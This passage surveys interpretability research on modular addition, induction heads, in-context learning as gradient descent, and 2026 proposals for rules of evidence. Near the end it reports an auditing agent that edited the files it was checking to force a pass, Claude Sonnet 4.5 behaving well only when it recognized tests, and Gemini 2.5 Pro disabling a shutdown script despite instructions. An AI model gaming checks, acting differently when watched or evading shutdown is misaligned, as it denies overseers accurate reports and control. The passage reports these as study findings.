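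McCracken and colleagues also argue that the Clock and the Pizza follow a common template, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of near-equivalent candidates. At frequency 14, these include the right answer and the answers 8 above and below it. Only the right answer scores well at every frequency. They support this with experiments on many designs and moduli, and conjecture that a similar template covers all groups, though they have not tested groups between the two extremes of simple cycles and full sets of shuffles. The Clock and the Pizza remain distinct under this template, since they still make different errors when a researcher isolates one circle.

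Other theorists have studied the course of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that a network of squaring neurons learns frequencies in steps. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows how the random starting weights determine which frequencies a two-layer network adopts. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) includes a proof that waves with random shifts solve the task in a wide enough network with standard neurons, but the proof does not show that such a network will learn this solution.

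Nanda and colleagues could not predict when grokking would happen. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) addresses this problem for groups in general. It calculates from the group alone which directions the network must find, and derives a law for the delay and an upper limit on accuracy. It makes these predictions before training, so the training results can prove them wrong.

### Proof for larger networks

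Proof was most useful where the usual experiments had stopped being informative. Ablations had supported both accounts of shuffling, and Wu and colleagues learned only from the failed proofs that they still didn't understand nearly half of their networks. The proofs' speed matters less, since checking all 14,400 inputs takes about two seconds.

Large language models have too many possible inputs to test them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 3 × 10²³ possible prompts of just five tokens. A compact proof would therefore be far more useful here than for modular arithmetic, but it needs an exact definition of a right answer. Arithmetic has one, but nobody has such a definition for a helpful or honest reply.

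The unexplained part of the network also makes proofs harder. Suppose 100 small errors, each of size 0.01, feed into one logit. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. With more layers, this allowance can grow until the guarantee is useless. In a one-layer transformer with no MLP, Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case error from simplifying several matrices separately was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, in which case better interpretability would not remove the problem.

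Strict proofs of this kind are therefore unlikely to cover a whole language model, though they might cover a small component with a precisely defined task. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of how errors typically combine. These estimates could be much tighter, but they would not rule out a rare input on which the errors all add up instead of partly cancelling.

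## Case: induction heads and gradient descent as accounts of in-context learning

Researchers could agree on what they were explaining in modular addition because it has an exact definition. In-context learning, a language model's ability to improve at a task from examples in its prompt, has at least two definitions. Some researchers measure few-shot accuracy, or how often the model gets a new case right after seeing several examples, such as English words with their French translations. Others measure how much better the model predicts words late in a text than words near its beginning. In 2022 mechanistic practitioners and learning theorists proposed different mechanisms for in-context learning, and part of the later disagreement came from the two definitions.

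### The argument for induction heads

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and later A again. An induction head makes B more likely to come next, with help from a head in an earlier layer:

1. At every position, a previous token head records which token came just before. At B, it records A.
2. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head looks for a position where the recorded token is A, and finds B.
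3. The induction head copies B to the current position, which raises B's logit.

The rule works for any A and B, even if they never appeared together in training. A one-layer transformer can't follow it, because a single head compares only the tokens themselves and has no record of what came before them.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. The heads would need to match loosely, so that a token similar to A leads to a prediction similar to B. To measure in-context learning, the team subtracted a model's loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. They studied 34 transformers and gave six arguments:

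1. Early in training, the score jumps from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, just as induction heads form. One-layer models don't show the jump.
2. A small design change lets a single head take the preceding token into account. With this change, one-layer models make the jump too, and two-layer models make it earlier.
3. Removing induction heads from small models greatly lowers the score.
4. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copy random sequences also do more abstract work. One helps translate between English, French and German.
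5. The weights of a small attention-only model show how its induction heads work, and why they should help with later tokens.
6. Small and large models look alike on all these measurements, so the same mechanism may be at work in both.

A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

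| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues are more open than most in the field about where their evidence is weak. They had no ablations for their largest models and trained each model only once. They also suggested that large models have room for other kinds of cooperating heads, which might form at the same time. "Medium" is still a generous grade for the bottom right cell, because if several kinds of head form together, a correlation can't show whether induction heads account for most in-context learning or a small part of it.

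The score itself was another reason for caution. After the jump, it was about the same for a two-layer model as for the one with 13 billion parameters, yet Maleki and colleagues describe few-shot learning as an ability that emerges as models grow. Most of the large models' advantage came in the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. The score can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose the loss is 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, and an ablation raises these to 3.4 and 2.8. The model now predicts both tokens worse, but its score has risen from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues saw the score rise when they ablated most of the other heads in small attention-only models, and offered a similar explanation.

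### Testing the three steps

The evidence was strongest for small attention-only models, but even there the three steps were incomplete. Redwood Research tested them on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, using the same activation swaps as for its bracket checker, and reported the outcome in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The researchers chose tokens after which induction was likely to help. Replacing the full output of the model's two induction heads with their output on other texts raised the loss on predictions after these tokens from 0.160 to 0.213, so the heads clearly mattered. The researchers then scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

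An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions that match best. Redwood tested the hypotheses about the query, key and value separately, then all three together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three steps above | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also allow for the average attention of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
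| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also allow for heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Redwood had asked some of the Anthropic team, who knew these heads best, to guess the 35% figure in advance, and their guesses were roughly right. But a reader who knew only the three steps would have expected a much higher figure. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues later refined the explanation again in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). They complained that researchers still had no agreed way to evaluate claims about which parts of a network produce a behavior.

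### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Learning theorists began with the regression prompts described earlier, in which a transformer sees pairs (x_i, y_i) and must predict the y for a new x. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the transformer fits an implicit linear model to the examples as it reads them. In this account, gradient descent updates the linear model's coefficients w while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

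With N examples, the error of the implicit model is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)².

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i.

If w starts at zero, the first term in the brackets disappears, and the prediction for a new input x after one step is

Δw·x = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x).

An attention head can compute this sum. Let the query be x, and let each example have key x_i and value y_i. The head multiplies the query by each key, weights the values by these products, and adds up the weighted values. Scaling the total by η/N gives exactly the prediction above. The construction requires that each token contain both x_i and y_i, and that the head skip the softmax, which normally turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1.

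For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow y = 2x. With a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.2, the head computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, half the correct answer of 6. The layer also subtracts its predictions for the two examples (1 and 2) from their outputs (2 and 4), which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer applies the same rule to these errors and adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Each further layer performs one more step of gradient descent.

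To find out whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. It predicted as accurately as one gradient step with the best step size, and after a simple rescaling its weights nearly matched the construction. Its predictions also worsened in the same way as gradient descent's when the inputs were larger than those in training. Mechanistic practitioners could accept this evidence too, since it concerns the weights of a trained network and shows that the match with gradient descent persists on unfamiliar data.

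The match was less direct for more realistic transformers. Models with several layers did better than the same number of gradient steps. To match a five-layer model, the researchers had to let their algorithm also transform the inputs, and they had to tune ten numbers. The match was worse with softmax attention. The researchers also tried putting each x and y in separate tokens, which is closer to ordinary text. A two-layer model then learned to bring neighboring tokens together in its first layer, much as a previous token head does, and matched one gradient step instead of two. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent.

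"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" described its trained transformers as mesa-optimizers, a term from AI safety for trained networks that run an optimization process of their own. Safety researchers worry that such a process could pursue goals the network's developers didn't intend. Olsson and colleagues had reported finding no evidence of mesa-optimizers in their language models. Both reports can be right. A network that fits a line to ten points is a very limited optimizer, and nobody had shown that the language models did even that.

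### Gradient descent or least squares

Least squares computes the exact coefficients that minimize squared error, and gradient descent approaches the same coefficients if it runs long enough. Maleki and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers' errors on regression prompts matched those of least squares. Such a match shows that a transformer solves the problem well, but it does not show which algorithm the transformer uses, because several would give the same final answer.

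Researchers disagree about what larger transformers do. Ekin Akyürek and co-authors found that only small models behave like gradient descent, while bigger ones behave like least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues think the bigger ones still use gradient descent, but with transformed inputs. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which takes into account the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

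Predictions after each step are more informative than the final one. In the example where the correct answer is 6, gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, so its predictions are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. Newton's method, which is second-order, can start with the same 3 and 4.5 but then reaches 5.63 and 5.98, because it squares the relative error at each step. If each layer performs one step, researchers can tell these algorithms apart by reading a prediction from every layer.

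*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training might not find the weights for any of these algorithms. Theorists later proved that, for one layer of linear attention, weights implementing gradient descent achieve the lowest possible training loss.

### Objections from pretrained language models

None of the transformers in these regression experiments had learned from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that researchers were running two claims together. The theory showed that some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent. It did not show that pretraining on text produces such weights. They pointed to several differences:

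- **Training.** The theorists trained their models on the same kind of regression problem that they tested. Language models learn to use examples without any such specialized training.
- **Weights.** At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the construction's query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros. LLaMA's real matrices have far fewer values near zero.
- **Step size.** The construction divides by the number of examples, so its weights would have to change whenever a prompt contained more or fewer of them.
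- **Order.** Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order. Language models' answers often change when someone reorders the examples.

Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, either putting up to eight examples in the model's prompt or using the same examples to update its weights. The ten most likely next tokens differed more between these two methods than between two prompts that listed the examples in different orders. On a news classification task, the updated model was right 42% of the time after eight examples and 69% after 512. Gradient descent needed many more examples to do about as well as in-context learning.

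The objection about zeros is weak, because a model could store x and y along rotated directions. Its matrices would then contain few zeros but do exactly the same calculation. The LLaMA comparison is indirect, since in the theory a transformer updates a small implicit model, not its own weights. Shen and colleagues tried updating only part of a single layer, but they could not search every place where an implicit model might be. The argument from order is harder to answer, because in-context learning was more sensitive to the order of examples than even those versions of gradient descent that take examples a few at a time.

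The theorists had made the positive claim, so they needed evidence from language models, and they had none. Von Oswald and colleagues stated their hypothesis for transformers trained on sequence prediction in general, and their title is unqualified, though they acknowledged that their findings probably explain only a limited part of a complex process. Their experiments support a much narrower claim, that small transformers trained on linear regression learn something close to gradient descent. In 2026, Maleki and colleagues called the idea that each layer performs one gradient step a "still-debated hypothesis", even for linear regression.

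### Induction heads that count

Other theorists have analyzed induction heads directly. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences generated by Markov chains, where the probability of each next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from a different chain, so the model had to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself.

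Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A C A. The first three A's were followed by B twice and C once, so a simple estimate for the next symbol is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. A statistical induction head makes this kind of estimate using all the symbols that followed earlier A's. The transformers learned to do this in three phases. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. Then they relied on how often each symbol had appeared, which in this example makes A the most likely prediction because it appears four times in seven, even though it never follows itself. Finally they switched rapidly to counting pairs. Edelman and colleagues found signs that relying on the frequency of single symbols may delay the switch to counting pairs.

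*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that these heads predict nearly as well as possible, but that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited training data. Maleki and colleagues still list Markov chains among the problems that most rigorous theory does not yet cover.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the weights of a modified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training on a minimal task. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time until the head appeared grew with the square of the context length. Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads appear abruptly but could not predict when. Practitioners could now check whether the same quadratic relationship holds for language models.

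### Which heads matter for few-shot learning

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, whose output seems to summarize the task. To find FV heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced each head's output with its average. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more likely.

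Yin and Steinhardt ablated up to 20% of the heads in 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, with randomly chosen heads as a control. Removing induction heads or FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy, and removing FV heads lowered it more. However, heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score fairly highly on the other, so they repeated the ablations but left the top 2% of the other type intact. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still lowered it severely. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

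The result was different on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for this gap than FV heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had chosen this measure openly and distinguished it from few-shot accuracy, but they also hoped it would capture in-context learning in general. Their claim about large models fails for few-shot accuracy in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. The correlation that Olsson and colleagues found early in training was real, but it could not show which heads would contribute most to in-context learning by the end of training.

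The comparison favors FV heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt picked FV heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but picked induction heads for where they attend in repeated random text. This makes the FV heads' larger effect on few-shot answers less surprising. They mostly tested the heads on separate tasks, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports ablations that show the same split between the two measures in three more models. Beyond the first few tokens, removing FV heads did more harm early in a text, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position. A measure that subtracts the loss at position 500 from the loss at position 50 would pick up harm that grows with position.

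Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. Removing their induction heads reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But MLPs can also matter, even for copying. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head from a 70-million-parameter model lowered its copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

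Induction heads may also matter to how few-shot learning develops during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and FV heads appeared after about 16,000. Many FV heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw an FV head become an induction head. They suspect that models need induction heads, the simpler mechanism, to learn FV heads. Ablating heads in a fully trained model can't test this, so they propose removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop.

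## Proposed rules of evidence and the replies to them

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence on induction heads claim by claim, which is unusual in interpretability. In 2026, four groups proposed rules that would make such openness or outside checking routine. These rules require much less mathematics than compact proofs or treating explanations as statistical estimates, and almost any author could follow them.

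### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Their running example is refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer. |
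| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Changing them affects refusal on prompts like those tested. |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked on this prompt. |

An author would have to name the estimand, state which rung the method reaches and which rung the claim needs, and list the alternatives that remain open. If the claim needs a higher rung than the method reaches, the author would have to either run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. Weakening the wording requires no new experiments, but moving a probing result up one rung takes a set of intervention experiments.

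Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers to measure how often the wording was stronger than the evidence. Of the 185 they could score, 99 (53.5%) used language from a higher rung than the method reached. In 76 cases the gap was one rung, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". In the other 23 it was two rungs, as when a paper reports that a model "encodes" something after only a probing study. The average rate of overstatement was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied work.

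These percentages are uncertain. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the main labels under human oversight. When seven models relabeled the claims from a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus itself gave 42%. The rules are also inconsistent, because the labeling instructions put "encodes" on the top rung and the checklist for authors puts it on the bottom one. An author could follow the checklist, write that a model "encodes" tense after a probing study, and still have the claim counted as two rungs too high in the pilot. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figures as evidence that findings are untrustworthy. They flagged the wording of one paper whose findings several groups had replicated.

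Counterfactuals, the top rung, are easier to test in a neural network than in medicine. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an ablation, but a doctor can't observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues point out that the researcher must still specify what stays fixed. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing the name mover heads has little effect if the backup heads aren't held fixed, because the backups can take over. To claim that a circuit is the only one, a researcher also has to rule out the alternatives, which no single counterfactual can do.

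### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that authors should separate validation from identification. A validation score, such as faithfulness, records what happened when researchers intervened. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the result to single out the proposed mechanism. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the circuit contains every pathway that matters and that the patch does not activate a dormant one. Claims about individual SAE features assume that the dictionary matches the features the model uses and is not just one of many that fit equally well.

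The author of a paper with a causal claim would have to

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence;
4. give, for each core assumption, a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

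Lin and Liu borrow this norm from econometrics, where economists still argue about whether an assumption holds but know which assumption is in dispute. Because the fourth requirement allows a description in place of a test, an author could comply with as little as a few paragraphs of pasted-in standard text. Lin and Liu acknowledge this danger and want reviewers to tell substantive statements from perfunctory ones.

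Their evidence that the field needs the rule comes from two audits. In the smaller one, a single coder examined ten prominent papers. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some. Five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three did so in part. The two that did distinguish them were both about how such scores can fail.

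In the larger audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. They again found no section dedicated to assumptions, and they counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can hardly show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so they were almost certain to find none. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

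Counting sections can also miss relevant work. In their paper on the indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues tested for missing pathways and reported the gaps they found, which meets much of the fourth requirement under another name. Lin and Liu nonetheless complain that the paper never addressed the problem of parallel pathways.

The rule has better support from cases in which an unstated assumption later failed. Lin and Liu cite Patrick Leask and co-authors, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same model. Anyone who had assumed that SAEs recover the model's own dictionary would have had to reconsider, and readers could have seen from a disclosure section which conclusions were at risk.

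### A public record of checks

The two conflicting accounts of how networks combine shuffles had both passed peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its main example of what the field lacks. Outsiders could not tell which account to trust until Wu and colleagues showed that each was partly right.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for material too small for a paper, such as a replication, a failed attempt or a criticism of one plot. Some of this already exists but is hard to find. In one forum comment, for example, a researcher reported applying causal scrubbing to the indirect object circuit and recovering only a fraction of the original logit difference. Users of the platform would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that stay open to revision. Software would link each claim to the results it depends on and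 alert the claim's followers if one of those results turned out to be false.

An invented audit illustrates the kind of error a guideline might catch. A model reads short patient descriptions and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers patch its components and judge each one's importance by the change in the probability of the word "urgent". The auditors instead measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", and find that several components the researchers judged important have no effect on it. Suppose the model gives 30% to "urgent", 30% to "non-urgent" and 40% to other words, and a patch changes these to 40%, 40% and 20%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by a third, but it is still only as likely as "non-urgent".

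Authors would need to share their code and exact settings. Most of the work would fall on the people who check other researchers' results, and they currently get little career credit for it. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and replications would help. They also point to biology, where the MIAME standard lists what researchers must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it.

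The shuffling dispute supports follow-up work more than it supports guidelines. Both original teams had already run the kinds of ablation a checklist would require, and Wu and colleagues got further by using compact proofs. A platform might have brought the three groups together sooner, but a guideline would have settled the dispute only if it had required something like compact proofs.

### Running the research again

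Some errors are invisible to anyone who only reads the paper. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system called MechEvalAgent that also runs the code. It marks a project against a checklist of yes-or-no items in three areas:

- coherence, including whether the conclusions match the recorded results;
- reproducibility, including whether the code runs and a fresh attempt gives the same numbers;
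- generalizability, meaning whether the findings extend to another model, new data or a related task.

They tried it on 30 projects, ten by human researchers and twenty by AI agents. Ten of the AI projects were replications of known studies, and the other ten were attempts at open questions, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. AI agents did two-thirds of the projects, so these figures don't estimate how often published interpretability research fails. The marking was also strict, because MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times and one failure was enough to fail an item. If each assessment independently had a 10% chance of wrongly failing a sound item, the item would fail about 27% of the time. Some of the coding errors were minor ones that the agents fixed a few steps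 later.

Other problems were serious. One AI-written report concluded that its results "strongly" supported the proposed circuit for indirect objects, although the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's. Another report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it came from the first 20 examples; the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. One human-written repository had no code for two of the experiments in its paper.

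Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the reviewers missed. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of items, but on only about 45% when it could not run the code. The reviewers took 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than three for the human repositories. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an AI-generated project and about an hour for a human one.

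The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them examined each project, so nobody knows how often two reviewers would have agreed. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check to justify a pass. Bai and colleagues tightened its access and instructions, which mostly solved the problem.

To take part, an author would have to supply a plan, working code, data and a guide to running them. The check would catch missing files and misreported numbers, but it wouldn't show whether the interpretation is right. The coset account of the shuffling networks might well have passed, even though it was incomplete.

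### Judging a method by what it can do

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, proposes a different remedy. It recommends that researchers start with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then pick a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

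The team reached this view partly through its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had been improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, but could not tell how much a somewhat lower error mattered. Practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. Results were also poor for unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model.

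Google DeepMind then deprioritized SAE research. The team still considers SAEs powerful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of whether it can recall facts about a person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks building a dataset for it works better.

One of the team's main examples is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown misaligned behavior in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's group subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

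Sometimes researchers don't need the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems and could disable a script that would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the script even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

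### Useful explanations and true ones

A practical test makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, and a simple baseline can partly serve as a null model. Suppose a probe seems to detect dishonest answers but actually responds to length. If 90% of the dishonest answers in the test are long and 90% of the honest ones are short, the probe is right 90% of the time. A program that counts words does equally well, which reveals that the probe's accuracy could come from length alone. If nobody thinks of that baseline, the probe looks useful until the developer trains the model to be brief. The probe then labels every answer honest, and its accuracy on an equal mix of honest and dishonest answers drops to 50%.

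Google DeepMind gives a similar warning about a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and misses strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. Researchers who want to rely on a method in new conditions therefore still need evidence about why it works.

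The 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 is hard to interpret because a vector that simply made the model behave worse would also raise the rate of misalignment, even if it had nothing to do with recognizing tests. Google DeepMind calls separating the intended effect from such side effects a core difficulty. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would be a natural control.

An explanation can also be true and have no practical use, as with the account of modular addition, which is among the best supported in the field. The DeepMind team holds work on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because the quirks of those models may not carry over to current systems. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the whole method of scoring. It argues that researchers who study a model's internals must compete with methods that avoid this extra effort, and that the work that survives is whatever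 beat the baseline, whether or not it produced any understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more sympathetic. It favors methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, but concedes that this preference could narrow the field.

Google DeepMind's best answer is that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one such task, Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. The task is easy to score, and researchers who find the goal have learned something true about the model. Its weakness is that the experimenters know the right answer only because they planted it. For properties that arise in ordinary training, the DeepMind team suggests deriving a prediction that could fail, such as that a particular minimal change to the prompt should stop a model from acting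 deceptively.

### Exploration before formal tests

Some practitioners reply that formal tests come too early. Anthropic argues that interpretability, unlike established fields, lacks measurements whose meaning is well understood. Its researchers call papers "Cargo-Cult Science" if they define a metric and measure it rigorously without showing that it tracks the property of interest. They count some of their own work on dictionary learning among these.

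The comparisons of SAEs with random baselines support this. A narrow error bar around an SAE's interpretability score doesn't help a reader who doesn't know that a partly random SAE scores almost as high. But researchers showed how little the score meant by using a null model, a standard statistical tool. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good objection to measuring an untested metric precisely, but a much weaker objection to testing the metric.

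Practitioners also disagree about how long exploration should last. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Lindsey's team starts from a puzzling behavior and tries many tools until it understands what is going on. The team finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide. Google DeepMind advises most researchers to explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would validate what they found.

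One reader commented that this attitude steers people away from important science, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team partly agrees and wants some of the field to do curiosity-driven research. But it expects that too many researchers will choose such work anyway, because they find it most appealing.

The 2026 proposals leave room for exploration. Lin and Liu's requirements apply only to papers that use causal language, and Joshi and colleagues say their checklist is not meant to discourage exploratory work. A researcher can have good reasons to postpone the formal tests, but they don't justify writing "the circuit" before running those tests.

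### What researchers have adopted

The clearest case of adoption is at Google DeepMind, where the team changed its research program before recommending the change to others. Lindsey's team at Anthropic works in a broadly similar way, though there is no evidence that it took the approach from DeepMind.

Adoption of the four 2026 proposals is harder to establish. Lin and Liu recommend that NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and similar conferences add their requirements to submission checklists, but they do not report that any has done so. The ten papers in their smaller audit date from 2023 and 2024, too early to show whether anyone has followed the advice. Lan and colleagues published their proposal in the main proceedings of the ACL conference in July 2026. The platform had no users when they wrote, and they planned to seek support through surveys and workshops. Bai and colleagues released the code for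 MechEvalAgent, and Joshi and colleagues released their data and labeling tools, but the only documented use of each release is by the group that made it.

Some parts of the proposals were already common practice. Bai and colleagues note that leading machine learning conferences ask authors about statistical significance and reproducibility. Even so, the most common consistency failure in their 30 projects was a missing measure of uncertainty.

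One critic thinks standards have also risen without formal rules. *High level approaches to rigor in interpretability*, whose author admits to a reputation as a "skeptic/hater" of mechanistic interpretability, describes much of the early work as "just-so stories" but reports a definite improvement since.
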